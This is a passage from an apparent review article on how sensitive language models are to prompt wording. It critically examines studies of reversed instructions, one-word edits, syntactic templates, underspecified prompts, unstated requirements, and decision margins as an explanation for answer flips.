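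The losses were larger with other labels, at 5.71 points with letters (not statistically significant) and 10.84 with Roman numerals. Scoring probably explains most of the difference, because a reply counted as correct only if it was exactly the right label. One Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost 32.5 points with letters and 1.2 with numbers. Labeling the options A to D instead of 1 to 4 can't have made the model that much worse at answering the questions, so the instruction mostly supplied the format of the reply.

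Incoherent prompts found by automated search may also sometimes work well partly because the model can infer the task from the input. But a model should still follow a clear instruction to do something else, so the cases that matter most for loose coupling are those where the instruction conflicts with what the input suggests.

### Reversed instructions and newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun Webson and Pavlick's templates on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to a repeat is *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026), which tested five Qwen3.5 models (0.8 to 27 billion parameters) on the same inputs under a normal instruction and a contrary one. Under the contrary instruction, the model had to give an incorrect option on a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the correct answer to an arithmetic problem.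 Each instruction had three wordings.

A model that doesn't know the right answer can appear to obey an instruction to avoid it. To exclude such cases, the researchers counted only items that the model got right under the normal instruction:

failure rate = P(original answer under the contrary instruction | right answer under the normal instruction)

These were the average failure rates on the multiple-choice tests:

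| Test | Smallest model, 0.8B (%) | Largest model, 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.63 | 1.38 |

A model that picked letters at random under the contrary instruction would fail about 25% of the time. The smallest model failed far more often, so it kept choosing the right answer despite the instruction, rather than answering at random. The largest model failed far less often than 25%, which it could do only by identifying the right answer and then avoiding it. That is hard to reconcile with the strong form of loose coupling, at least for this model and these instructions.

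Larger models also failed less often on sentiment and on most of the arithmetic. The exception was MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, which shows that better performance on a task doesn't guarantee better control over how a model performs it. The largest model solved 97% of these problems under the normal instruction, but when told to double the answer, it failed to do so more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

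The instruction's wording affected the failure rate most in the models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which were between mostly ignoring the contrary instruction and mostly following it. This is what we would expect if models weigh the input against the instruction. Slightly more emphatic wording can decide the outcome when the two are nearly balanced, but it matters little when one is much stronger. The weak form of loose coupling therefore fits these middle-sized models better than the smallest or largest ones.

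The experiment tested only five models from one family, the largest much smaller than the leading commercial models, and every contrary instruction stated the reversal openly. Even so, models have clearly become better at following such instructions over time. Webson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jang, Ye and Seo in which OPT and InstructGPT followed negated instructions far less well than 13-year-olds did. Other habits may be harder to override than choosing the right answer. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) proposes tests for several, such as asking for a long essay with no paragraph breaks.

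### One word against a familiar problem

A reversal is easier to miss when it changes a single word in a long and familiar prompt. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode and had six commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write Python programs for the altered versions. In one series of edits, a language model replaced one word at a time to change the requirement, for instance "max" with "min". In another, the researchers deleted more and more of the text.

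They ran every program on the tests for the original problem. Passing means the program still solves that problem, which is good after a deletion but usually bad after a reversal.

About 85% of programs still passed after the deletions, hardly fewer than with the full text, which left 8% to 15% of problems unsolved. After word reversals, 46% still passed. The researchers count the other 54% as cases in which the model adapted to the new requirement, although their conclusion contradicts this result by putting the figure at "fewer than half". By this measure, the models could usually solve a problem with most of its text missing, but they often missed a word that reversed the requirement.

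The 54% needs correcting because some programs would have failed on the unaltered problem too. Among the problems that the models could otherwise solve, the reversals changed the outcome for roughly 46% to 50%. The researchers had no tests for the altered problems, so a changed outcome doesn't mean that the new program was right. Some programs that passed the original tests may also have been correct for the altered problem, since nobody checked whether each new word made the old solution wrong.

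The amount of text deleted is also in doubt. The paper reports that 90% of the prompt was deleted, but it also says each of the ten steps deleted 10% of the *remaining* words. Ten such steps would leave 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the text, a loss of about 65%. The models may have been less tolerant of missing text than the 90% figure suggests.

Much of that tolerance came from the name of the function the program had to define. After heavy deletion, replacing this name with a neutral word lowered the median pass rate from above 85% to 65%. Such names often summarize the task, and the problems are well known, so a model could recognize the exercise and recall its usual solution.

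The function's name also makes the reversal test less fair. If a function is called "maxProfit" and one sentence asks for the minimum, the sentence could be a mistake. A human programmer might ask which was intended, but the prompt required code, so the models could not easily ask. With the name hidden, the share of programs that still passed after a reversal fell from 46% to 34%. This suggests conflicting clues account for some of the apparent disregard for the new word, though hiding the name also makes any problem harder to solve.

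When the function name was hidden, versions of the models that reasoned before answering showed no significant difference from ordinary versions in how they responded to reversals.

A model that writes the same program for "max" and "min" could pass an invariance test even though the requirement has no effect on its output, like the imaginary model that answered "pull" to every prompt. This is the most extreme form of loose coupling, and it shows that an instruction's meaning can fail to control the output through excessive invariance as well as through brittleness. Webson and Pavlick made the same criticism of T0, which performed more steadily than comparable models partly because it distinguished less between proper and misleading instructions.

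### How large a change counts as a response

When an edit changes the meaning of a prompt, it also changes the wording, and the model may be reacting only to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure by itself doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

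They recommend pairing every change of meaning with a paraphrase that alters about as much text, and testing whether the change of meaning has a larger effect. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical decisions, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. In a test on matching biographies to occupations, Yang, Levy and colleagues found a small gender effect that was consistently in one direction, which general instability would not produce. Direction is especially useful for testing instructions, because the new instruction determines how the answer should change. For example, if the new instruction tells the model to give the opposite sentiment, only one answer is right.

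Farajidizaji and Raina's results meet this standard well, because random changes of answer could not have brought the largest model's failure rate down to 4%. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* is weaker, because it has no series of single-word edits that left the requirement unchanged. The closest is a series that replaced ordinary words with obscure ones, such as "characters" with "phonemes". The first of these edits alone lowered pass rates by 25 to 35 points, so the models may have reacted to "min" partly as they would to any unexpected word. But those edits were also meant to change the problem, so they are a poor baseline.

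### When the sentence pattern replaces the meaning

A model may be relying on an instruction's grammatical pattern rather than its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most geography questions in the training text follow that pattern and most food questions follow another, the pattern predicts the topic, and a model can learn to use it as a shortcut to the kind of answer required.

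To create this situation deliberately, the researchers further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences built from pairs of names in Wikipedia. Each type of relation between the names, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was otherwise neutral. For example, the sentences about countries linked the two names only with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The form of the sentence was therefore the main clue to the relation.

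To separate the pattern from the meaning, the researchers then replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words while keeping the parts of speech in the same order, and paraphrased the sentence so that the pattern changed but the meaning didn't. They also put each pair of names into sentences that the model had learned to associate with a different subject. These are the percentages of correct completions for the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model:

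| Version of the sentence | Usual subject's pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 84 | 50 |

With the original words, switching to another subject's pattern lowered accuracy by 54 points, even though the sentence still meant only that the two names were connected. The two smaller models lost 51 and 41 points, so the larger model was not clearly more robust. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference when the sentence kept its usual pattern. In this setting, the sentence's form influenced the answer more than its literal meaning did.

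The random-word results complicate the claim that syntax was responsible. The paper's leading example is "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the pattern of "Where is Paris located?", to which a model still answered "France". But the three models gave the correct answer to only 13% to 24% of such questions, even with the usual pattern. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relied on syntax should do well on both antonyms and random words. These models did well only on antonyms, so they must also have relied on the words in some way, perhaps only on whether they form a normal sentence.

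The researchers looked for the same effect in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that fits many tasks into fixed templates. On sentiment classification, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms was 85% for templates from the usual domain and 48% for those from outside it. The figures for GPT-4o were 69% and 36%, but the researchers call these results speculative because they couldn't confirm what it was trained on. They didn't test any reasoning models.

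The way the templates were sorted makes this gap hard to interpret. A template counted as inside the domain for an item if the model answered that item correctly with the template's original wording, and as outside if it didn't. A template that worked or failed is likely to do the same after a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the cause. Any brittle model would show such a gap, so the result is poor evidence that syntax in particular is the cause.

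The experiment with specially trained models doesn't have that problem, but its neutral sentences didn't specify which fact was wanted. A person can be "associated with" a birthplace, an occupation or a religion, and in training the sentence's form determined which one was meant. Form was therefore the most informative clue available to the model. The experiment shows that training can make a sentence's form decide the answer when the words leave it undecided. Testing whether form would also override a clear request would require naming the relation in the sentence and then switching to the form used for a different relation.

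## Experiments that make the task clearer

The neutral sentences in the experiment by Shaib and colleagues left several answers open, and according to the underspecification account, many ordinary prompts do the same. If rewording a prompt shifts a model from one reasonable reading to another, the prompt writer is partly responsible for the variation, and a clearer prompt should reduce it.

Human language often leaves things unspecified, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out, and people usually guess what the speaker wants. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) compared people and models at this kind of guessing. Models trained only to predict text did poorly, while large models trained on human feedback came close to the human participants or beat them. So how much a vague prompt hurts performance depends on the model as well as the writer.

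Kim and colleagues showed that wording can make a model favor one reading. They gave three small models the same pairs of sentences and three permitted labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), and changed only which relation the prompt emphasized. Emphasizing contradiction raised the share of contradictions that Qwen3-4B caught from 80.7% to 97.0%, and the share that Mistral 7B caught from 18.7% to 45.2%. Most of the other shifts also followed the emphasis, though the entailment prompt made Mistral choose "entailment" slightly less often. Whether one sentence contradicts another or merely doesn't follow from it is a matter of judgement, and the emphasis changed how the models made that judgement. Since the prompts were not paraphrases, these shifts are a response to meaning rather than brittleness.

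### Bare prompts against full instructions

Pecher and colleagues tested the account directly by comparing ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three benchmarks: SST2, where the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative; AG News, where it assigns a news story to one of four topics; and MMLU. One minimal prompt for SST2 was just the review sentence followed by "All in all, the film was". The instruction prompts named the task and listed the permitted labels.

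The researchers ran three LLaMA models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. These are some of the accuracies they got by comparing the probabilities of the labels, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets:

| Model | Test | Minimal prompts (%) | Instruction prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, base | MMLU | 43.63 (14.39) | 57.01 (0.6) |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, base | SST2 | 69.21 (7.25) | 85.37 (4.28) |
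| LLaMA-3.1 8B, tuned | MMLU | 51.24 (20.67) | 68.86 (0.73) |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, base | SST2 | 82.6 (5.06) | 77.59 (11.89) |
| LLaMA-2 13B, base | AG News | 60.45 (7.62) | 49.44 (3.81) |
| LLaMA-2 13B, tuned | AG News | 61.57 (3.78) | 70.36 (1.33) |

The MMLU results are what the account predicts, but most of the deviation of 14.39 comes from three prompts on which the model did no better than guessing. The paper reports an average of 52.72% for prompts with above-average label probabilities and 22.43% for those with below-average ones. Given the overall mean of 43.63%, seven prompts must have been in the higher group and three in the lower, and that split reproduces the deviation exactly. The paper doesn't identify the three, but exactly three of the ten prompts end without a cue such as "Answer:" or "I think it is", so nothing in particular prompted the model to produce a letter next. The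 deviation among the seven prompts in the higher group was 4.55, still far above the 0.6 for instruction prompts.

Part of that remaining difference may come from how the prompts end. All ten MMLU instruction prompts end with "Answer:", while the minimal prompts end in many different ways, and the last few words strongly influence which word comes next. The instruction prompts for the other two tests also share an ending. The comparison therefore changes both how clearly the prompt states the task and how much the prompts differ from one another. Giving the minimal prompts a common ending would have separated these two factors.

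Instructions also failed in several cases. On AG News, all three base models did better with minimal prompts. With base LLaMA-3.2 on SST2, instructions lowered accuracy by 5 points and more than doubled the deviation. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the AG News data and with the models. The wording of the labels may have contributed. The instructions were specific but described the task badly, because they offered "technology" for a category that covers science and technology, and a story about a new species of frog fits none of the four options. Base LLaMA-2 gave that category's label an average probability of 0.04%, against 1.5% to 2.8% for the others.

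The researchers also let the models write replies and searched the replies for a label. With minimal prompts, base LLaMA-3.1 got 4.1% right on SST2, with a deviation of 3.6. It mostly went on describing the film instead of giving a label. Instructions raised its accuracy to 72.7% and its deviation to 21.3. The deviation was lower with minimal prompts only because the model failed consistently. The tuned version with instructions reached 91.3%, with a deviation of 1.3.

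Examples can make a task clear without describing it. On SST2, adding two worked examples per label to the minimal prompts raised tuned LLaMA-3.1's score from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced its deviation from 4.0 to 0.4. This is good evidence for the account, although the same examples raised the base version's deviation from 7.3 to 20.0.

Adding examples to the instruction prompts made almost no difference on SST2 and AG News. On SST2, base LLaMA-3.1 gave "negative" an average probability of 22.79% without examples and 22.75% with them. With minimal prompts, adding examples had raised it from 0.6% to 11.4%. Four labelled reviews should have changed the probability more than they did in the instruction prompts, so the examples may never have reached the model in this condition. The paper's advice to combine instructions with examples is therefore less well supported than its separate results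 for instructions and for examples.

### Tiny probabilities

Under minimal prompts, the permitted labels were very unlikely to come next. Base LLaMA-3.1 gave the four AG News labels a combined probability of about 0.06%.

The accuracies count against Pecher and colleagues' view that choosing between such small numbers is close to random. Even the weaker minimal prompts got about 66% of AG News stories right with that model, and guessing would get 25%. Low probabilities don't imply a small margin between the labels. From the formula for turning logits into probabilities,

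P(positive) / P(negative) = exp(z_positive − z_negative)

so the sum over the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 express the same preference as 0.6 and 0.3. What the low values do show is that the model expected some other word. After "All in all, the film was", a writer would put "great" or "dull", hardly ever "positive", and the scoring ignores those words even though they answer the question.

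Label probability is still a useful sign of a good prompt. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.337 for LLaMA-2, so it accounted for about 57%, 28% and 11% of the variance in accuracy. Within every combination of base model, test and prompt type, the prompts with above-average label probabilities were more accurate. The relation does not hold between prompt types, however. For base LLaMA-3.1 on AG News, the better instruction prompts made the labels about 500 times as likely as the better minimal prompts did, but their accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 75.0% for the minimal prompts.

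### What the probes can show

Pecher and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity. At each layer, they recorded the activity for a set of labelled items, fitted a weighted sum of the recorded values to predict the right label, and tested the result on new items. For the two LLaMA-3 models, the probes did well in the middle layers whichever kind of prompt the model had received. Their accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell to about chance in the last layers. For LLaMA-2, probe accuracy fell at much earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the models can solve the task internally, and that underspecification harms performance near the output.

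The probes can't establish this conclusion. A sentiment probe is trained on labelled reviews, and the labels determine what it detects. If it succeeds, the model's activity contains information about the review's sentiment, and probably also about its subject and whether it mentions an actor. The model could represent sentiment without having understood an instruction to report it, just as a decent reader notices a review's tone without being asked to. The minimal prompts contained no such instruction. This simpler explanation fits the similar results for the two kinds of prompt, since both used the same reviews.

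MMLU is a better case for the researchers, because the model has to work out the right option, which isn't a feature of the text in the way tone is. On MMLU, the instruction prompts gave clearly higher probe accuracy in the middle layers of LLaMA-3.1. But that suggests the instructions affected the model's internal processing as well as its output, which would count against the claim that the damage comes late.

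The fall in probe accuracy in the last layers is also doubtful evidence of lost information. A model's output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final vector, so the difference between the logits for "positive" and "negative" is a linear classifier. For base LLaMA-3.1 with instructions, that classifier got 85% of SST2 right. If the probes read the same vector, a good linear probe existed at the final layer and training failed to find it. To learn whether a model has taken in an instruction, researchers would need to keep the review fixed, change the task, and look for activity that changes with the task, including signs of a competing task when the examples are ambiguous.

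### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A prompt can state its task clearly and still leave out much of what the writer cares about. For example, a prompt for a travel adviser might not mention visa reminders. *What Prompts Don't Say* measures how often models meet such requirements without being told to, and how consistently.

Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included ten of the 20, and every requirement appeared equally often across the prompts. The researchers checked the replies of Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini against all 20, using scripts or a language model as judge. A human annotator agreed with the judge 95.6% of the time.

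Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of replies that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models guessed requirements about format in 70.7% of cases, but guessed those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather, in only 22.9%.

Leaving requirements unstated also made behaviour vary more between prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Some stated requirements conflict, such as making an explanation accessible to beginners and describing how the code handles errors. After the researchers removed requirements with conflicts, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements. For unstated ones, it was 7.9 points in the main text and 7.1 in the appendix.

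Some of this gap arises because a requirement that nearly every reply meets has less room to vary than one that three quarters of replies meet. With 100 test inputs, randomness in the replies alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 4 points at 75%, but only 1.4 at 98%. The prompts also differed in which other requirements they stated, and some of these may reasonably have implied the missing one. So the 7 or 8 points don't measure brittleness under paraphrase.

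The 0.8 figure is more informative because it shows that when a prompt stated a requirement and nothing conflicted with it, compliance hardly changed with the rest of the list. The instruction therefore firmly controlled the output, at least while its own wording stayed the same, as it did in every prompt here.

Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt stated 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" dropped by 81.3 points, although the researchers saw no obvious conflict with the other requirements. Underspecification doesn't explain these losses, because the prompt stated every requirement.

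Writers also have trouble knowing what they left out. Yang and colleagues work out how many replies a developer must read to have a 95% chance of noticing a missing requirement:

N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it when it applies, and n is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time when it applies, and the developer always notices, then N is about 29. A developer who reads ten replies and sees nothing wrong has learned very little about whether the model follows such a requirement.

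### Texts that people dispute

Sometimes the prompt is clear enough but the text being classified is ambiguous. If this kind of ambiguity causes brittleness, models should change their answers mostly on the texts that people disagree about. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using yes-or-no classifications from 14 political science studies, such as whether a passage contains moral rhetoric. They labelled 100 texts from each study themselves, without discussing the hard cases.

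They then built 64 prompts for each study by including or leaving out six components, among them the definition of the topic, the classification rules and a cue to reason step by step. Seven open models labelled every text under every prompt. If a share p of the prompts produced a "yes", the measure of disagreement is

2p(1 − p)

which is the chance that two prompts drawn at random give different labels. It is 0 when all the prompts agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

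Six of the seven models gave significantly less consistent answers on texts the human coders had disagreed about. In the seven studies where the coders agreed more, GPT-OSS-20B's inconsistency was 0.041 on undisputed texts and 0.165 on disputed ones. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest of the seven, whose inconsistency was unrelated to whether the coders had disagreed, at 0.186 on undisputed texts and 0.173 on disputed ones.

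The texts on which all three coders agreed still matter because they make up 1,005 of the 1,400. Multiplying each average by the number of texts shows that, for the six models that fit the pattern, between 41% and 54% of all the disagreement between prompts fell on these texts. Some of them may be ambiguous too, since three people can agree by chance. On this evidence, ambiguity that people can see accounts for roughly half of the instability in these models.

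Even that half isn't all brittleness. A prompt without the classification rules defines the task less precisely than one with them, so a change of label can be a proper response to different information. The result also can't distinguish the effect of ambiguity from the effect of close decisions, because a text that people label differently is likely to be a near tie for a model.

Nakamura and colleagues got more direct evidence by rewriting the instructions for one study, which classified discussions of an adversary's domestic politics. They added sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too. The coders had seen the texts before and had developed the new rules themselves, which probably helped them but can't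 have helped the models in the same way. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions, so changes that make a prompt clearer to people can make it harder for a weak model.

### What remains when the prompt is complete

How much brittleness underspecification can explain depends heavily on how bare the prompts were. For base LLaMA-3.1, Pecher and colleagues' instructions removed over 99% of the variance between prompts on MMLU and about 65% on SST2, but for base LLaMA-3.2 they increased the variance on SST2 more than fivefold. Xie and colleagues' program, which rewrites prompts to use precise terms and explicit directives, cut the variance in code generation by up to 40.7%. These figures measure different things and can't meaningfully be averaged. Underspecification explains most of the instability of prompts that name neither the task nor the labels, and perhaps half where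 the categories are a matter of judgement.

Underspecification explains much less of the layout effects. Pecher and colleagues list Sclar and colleagues' experiment among those with underspecified prompts, but its prompts contained an instruction and worked examples. In the stereotype test, where the results depended heavily on two colons, it is hard to think of a second task that the colons would have suggested.

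*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) isolates the remaining variation by defining instruction sensitivity as variation between wordings when the task and permitted outputs stay the same. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) includes a test that nearly fits this definition. A language model rated how exposed 1,000 work tasks are to automation, using an original prompt and three paraphrases that kept all of its content, including every rule, numerical threshold and permitted value. The paraphrases agreed with the original on whether a task was exposed at all in 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of cases, so between 11% and 16% of these labels changed.

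The underspecification account needs independent evidence that a prompt was ambiguous, such as competent readers who disagree about what it asks or how it applies to the item. A defender could reply that no prompt is complete, and that some rule about exposure must still have been vague. But this is true of almost any instruction in ordinary language, so it explains nothing by itself, and if every flip counted as proof of ambiguity, no result could count against the account. Where readers agree and the model still flips, the cause must lie in how the model handles the wording or in how close the decision was. In the *Atlas* test, 96% to 98% of the ratings stayed within one step of the original on the exposure scale, as they would if most of the changes were close decisions.

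## Where answers flip: close decisions and the mathematics of sensitivity

If close decisions cause flips, as they may have in the *Atlas* test, a short calculation shows how many flips to expect and on which items.

### From margin to flip rate

Let m be the decision margin under the original wording. Rewording the prompt changes it by some amount d, and the answer flips if d is below −m. Suppose that d varies randomly between rewordings, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then

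P(flip) = P(d < −m) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If s = 0.5 and the margin is 0.2, the leading answer is only 1.2 times as likely as the runner-up, and the chance of a flip is Φ(−0.4), or about 34%. With the same s and a margin of 2, the leading answer is 7.4 times as likely, and the chance is Φ(−4), or about 0.003%. In a test with 100 items of the first kind and 900 of the second, rewording the prompt should flip about 34.5 of the close items and 0.03 of the others. That is about 3.5% of all items, and nearly all the flips are among the close items.

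Random shifts also lower accuracy, because the leading answer is usually more likely to be right than the runner-up. Suppose the leading answer is right on 55 of the 100 close items and the runner-up is right on 35. If 34.5% of these items flip, the model loses about 19 right answers and gains about 12, which lowers accuracy on the whole test by 0.7 points. A small loss of accuracy after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit removed information.

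Flips depend only on the ratio of m to s. Dividing every logit by the same number, a common way to make a model's probabilities more realistic, scales the margins and the shifts equally, so it can't prevent any flips.

### Missing accents and typos

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six open models on French questions with three kinds of everyday error: missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), missing accents ("ecole" for "école") and typos that replace a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. They built 4,200 sets of inputs from seven kinds of task, such as reading comprehension and mathematics. Each set had an original, a version with a few errors and a version with about twice as many. In the version with more errors, about 5% of the words were missing an apostrophe, or about 10% had one of the other errors.

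To keep the questions answerable, the researchers left numbers unchanged, excluded typos that produced another common word, and had two language models screen every set. Three people checked a random sample of 210, and all three agreed on 98% of the initial ratings. The task instruction stayed the same throughout.

The table gives results for the more heavily edited version on the 3,360 sets the researchers kept for testing. For the last column, they sorted each model's originally correct answers by the gap in probability between the top two options and divided them into four equal groups.

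| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Answers that changed (%) | Right-to-wrong flips that came from the lowest-margin quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0 | 1.79 | 5.9 | 86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.4 | 1.31 | 4.9 | 83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.7 | 0.68 | 4.5 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4 | 1.34 | 11.5 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9 | 1.16 | 6.7 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7 | 0.63 | 5.4 | 87 |

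If flips were unrelated to the margin, the last column would be about 25% in every row. With fewer errors in the input, the figures ranged from 73% to 97%, higher than in the table for every model except Qwen3 32B. The number of changed answers was three to nine times the net drop in correct answers, because many flips went from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

The formula predicts this pattern, but the test is easy to pass, because any disturbance that is small compared with most margins will flip the lowest-margin items first, whatever its cause. The result does show that these edits were small disturbances. Outside the lowest-margin quarter, Qwen3 32B went from right to wrong on about 0.25% of the items (5 of roughly 2,000). Gemma 3 4B, the weakest of the six models, did so on about 4%, which is harder to attribute to close calls.

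Yu and colleagues also measured how far the margins moved. Averaged over all items, the correct answer's lead fell by only 0.10 to 0.22, but on the items that went from right to wrong, it fell by between 0.9 and 3.8. Some items may be much more sensitive than others, but selection explains at least part of the difference, because an item flips only if its margin falls far enough to erase the correct answer's lead. In the imaginary test, the average shift is zero, yet the close items that flip have moved by 0.53 on average.

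Selection also complicates an experiment in which the researchers deleted the misspelled words. Across all items, the models did better with the misspelled words than without them, so they were still getting information from these words. On the items that had flipped, the two smaller Gemma models did better with the words deleted. This doesn't necessarily mean that the misspellings had misled them, because the researchers chose those items for having done badly when misspelled, and almost any other version of the same question would tend to do better.

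Running the edited text through a spelling checker recovered part of the loss, 0.21 to 0.92 points. Adjusting the models' confidence made their probabilities more realistic but did not change their accuracy, as expected from the ratio m/s.

### Reordered options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested the link between margins and flips on a larger scale, with 41 open models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It kept the wording the same and rotated the answer options so that each option appeared once at each letter. A question counts as flipping if the model chooses different content in different rotations. For example, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four rotations of a question about the energy a radiator gives off, so its answers were heat, electrical, solar and light.

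The researchers tested how well the gap between the top two options under the original order separated flipping questions from stable ones. They used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one. An AUC of 0.5 means the gap does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The median AUC over all pairs of model and benchmark was 0.85.

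Even if the margin account were exactly right, the AUC would be below 1, because chance determines which of the close items flip. In the imaginary test with 1,000 items, it would be about 0.97. Real tests shouldn't be expected to reach that number, since it depends on how the margins are spread, but it shows that an AUC of 0.85 is compatible with margins explaining much of why some items flip and others don't.

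Ok and colleagues checked two ways the figure could be misleading. First, they had measured the gap on one of the answers they also used to decide whether a question flipped. Leaving that answer out lowered the AUC in one comparison from 0.87 to 0.82. Second, the gap might only reflect difficulty, since models often get close questions wrong. But among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, the gap still distinguished those where the wrong answer changed from those where it stayed the same, with an AUC of 0.76.

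More accurate models flipped less, with a correlation of −0.95. Part of this is arithmetic. Every question whose answer flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with K options and accuracy A, the share of questions that flip can't exceed K(1 − A). For a model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions, the limit is 20%. With four options, the limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or less, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88. This is probably because better models have wider margins on most questions. These questions all had right answers, though, and in opinion surveys the relation between uncertainty and flips can be reversed.

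### Noise and bias

A shift in the score can be random or can favour a particular answer. When researchers rotate the options, they can separate how often answers change from where the changed answers go. A stable question lands once on each letter, so it adds equally to the counts for A, B, C and D. Any unevenness must come from the questions that flip, and Ok and colleagues prove that

unevenness of all answers = share of questions that flip × unevenness of the flipping questions' answers

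where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that flips on 40% of questions with an unevenness of 0.05 gets the same overall score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 0.20. The first model makes many close decisions with a slight preference for certain letters. The second makes fewer, but its letter preference is strong.

Different remedies work on different parts of this product. Estimating a model's preference for each letter and dividing it out spread the flipping answers more evenly but hardly changed how many questions flipped. Multiplying together each option's probabilities under one order and its reverse prevented many more flips. About 16% of all questions stopped flipping, and 1% started.

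This fits the margin account. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so the two orders' shifts partly cancel. If a developer averaged the scores over k rewordings with independent shifts, s would fall to s/√k. For an item with a margin of 0.2, averaging over four rewordings would cut the chance that the answer differs from the original from 34% to 21%. Averaging makes answers more stable but not necessarily correct. In the tests by Ok and colleagues, multiplying the probabilities raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points.

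With commercial models, some of the apparent sensitivity is randomness. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in different orders, then repeated one of the orders. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the prompt was repeated exactly and 1.6% when the options were reordered. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers after reordering (21.0%) than after an exact repeat (16.8%). Close decisions would also make answers change on an exact repeat, because a model that samples its answer at random will often pick the runner-up in a near tie. A researcher who tests such a model once on each of two wordings can't tell how many of the flips are due to the wording.

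### A shift that follows a rule

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found shifts that were far from random. They gave four multimodal models, which take images as well as text, yes-or-no questions about pictures, and then added an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The margin here is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so its sign shows which answer leads. The new margin was close to a linear function of the old one:

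m_new ≈ a × m_old + b

For LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05 on questions about whether an object was in the picture. The line accounted for 90% of the variance in the new margins. The new margins had only about 58% of the spread of the old ones, a ratio given by dividing the slope by the correlation of 0.95. The margins therefore did shrink, and the slope below 1 was not just an artefact of noisy measurements.

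Under this rule, the model still answers "yes" only if the old margin was above −b/a, or about 1.9. Adding the random shift to the formula for a "yes" answer gives

P(yes becomes no) = Φ(−(a × m + b)/s)

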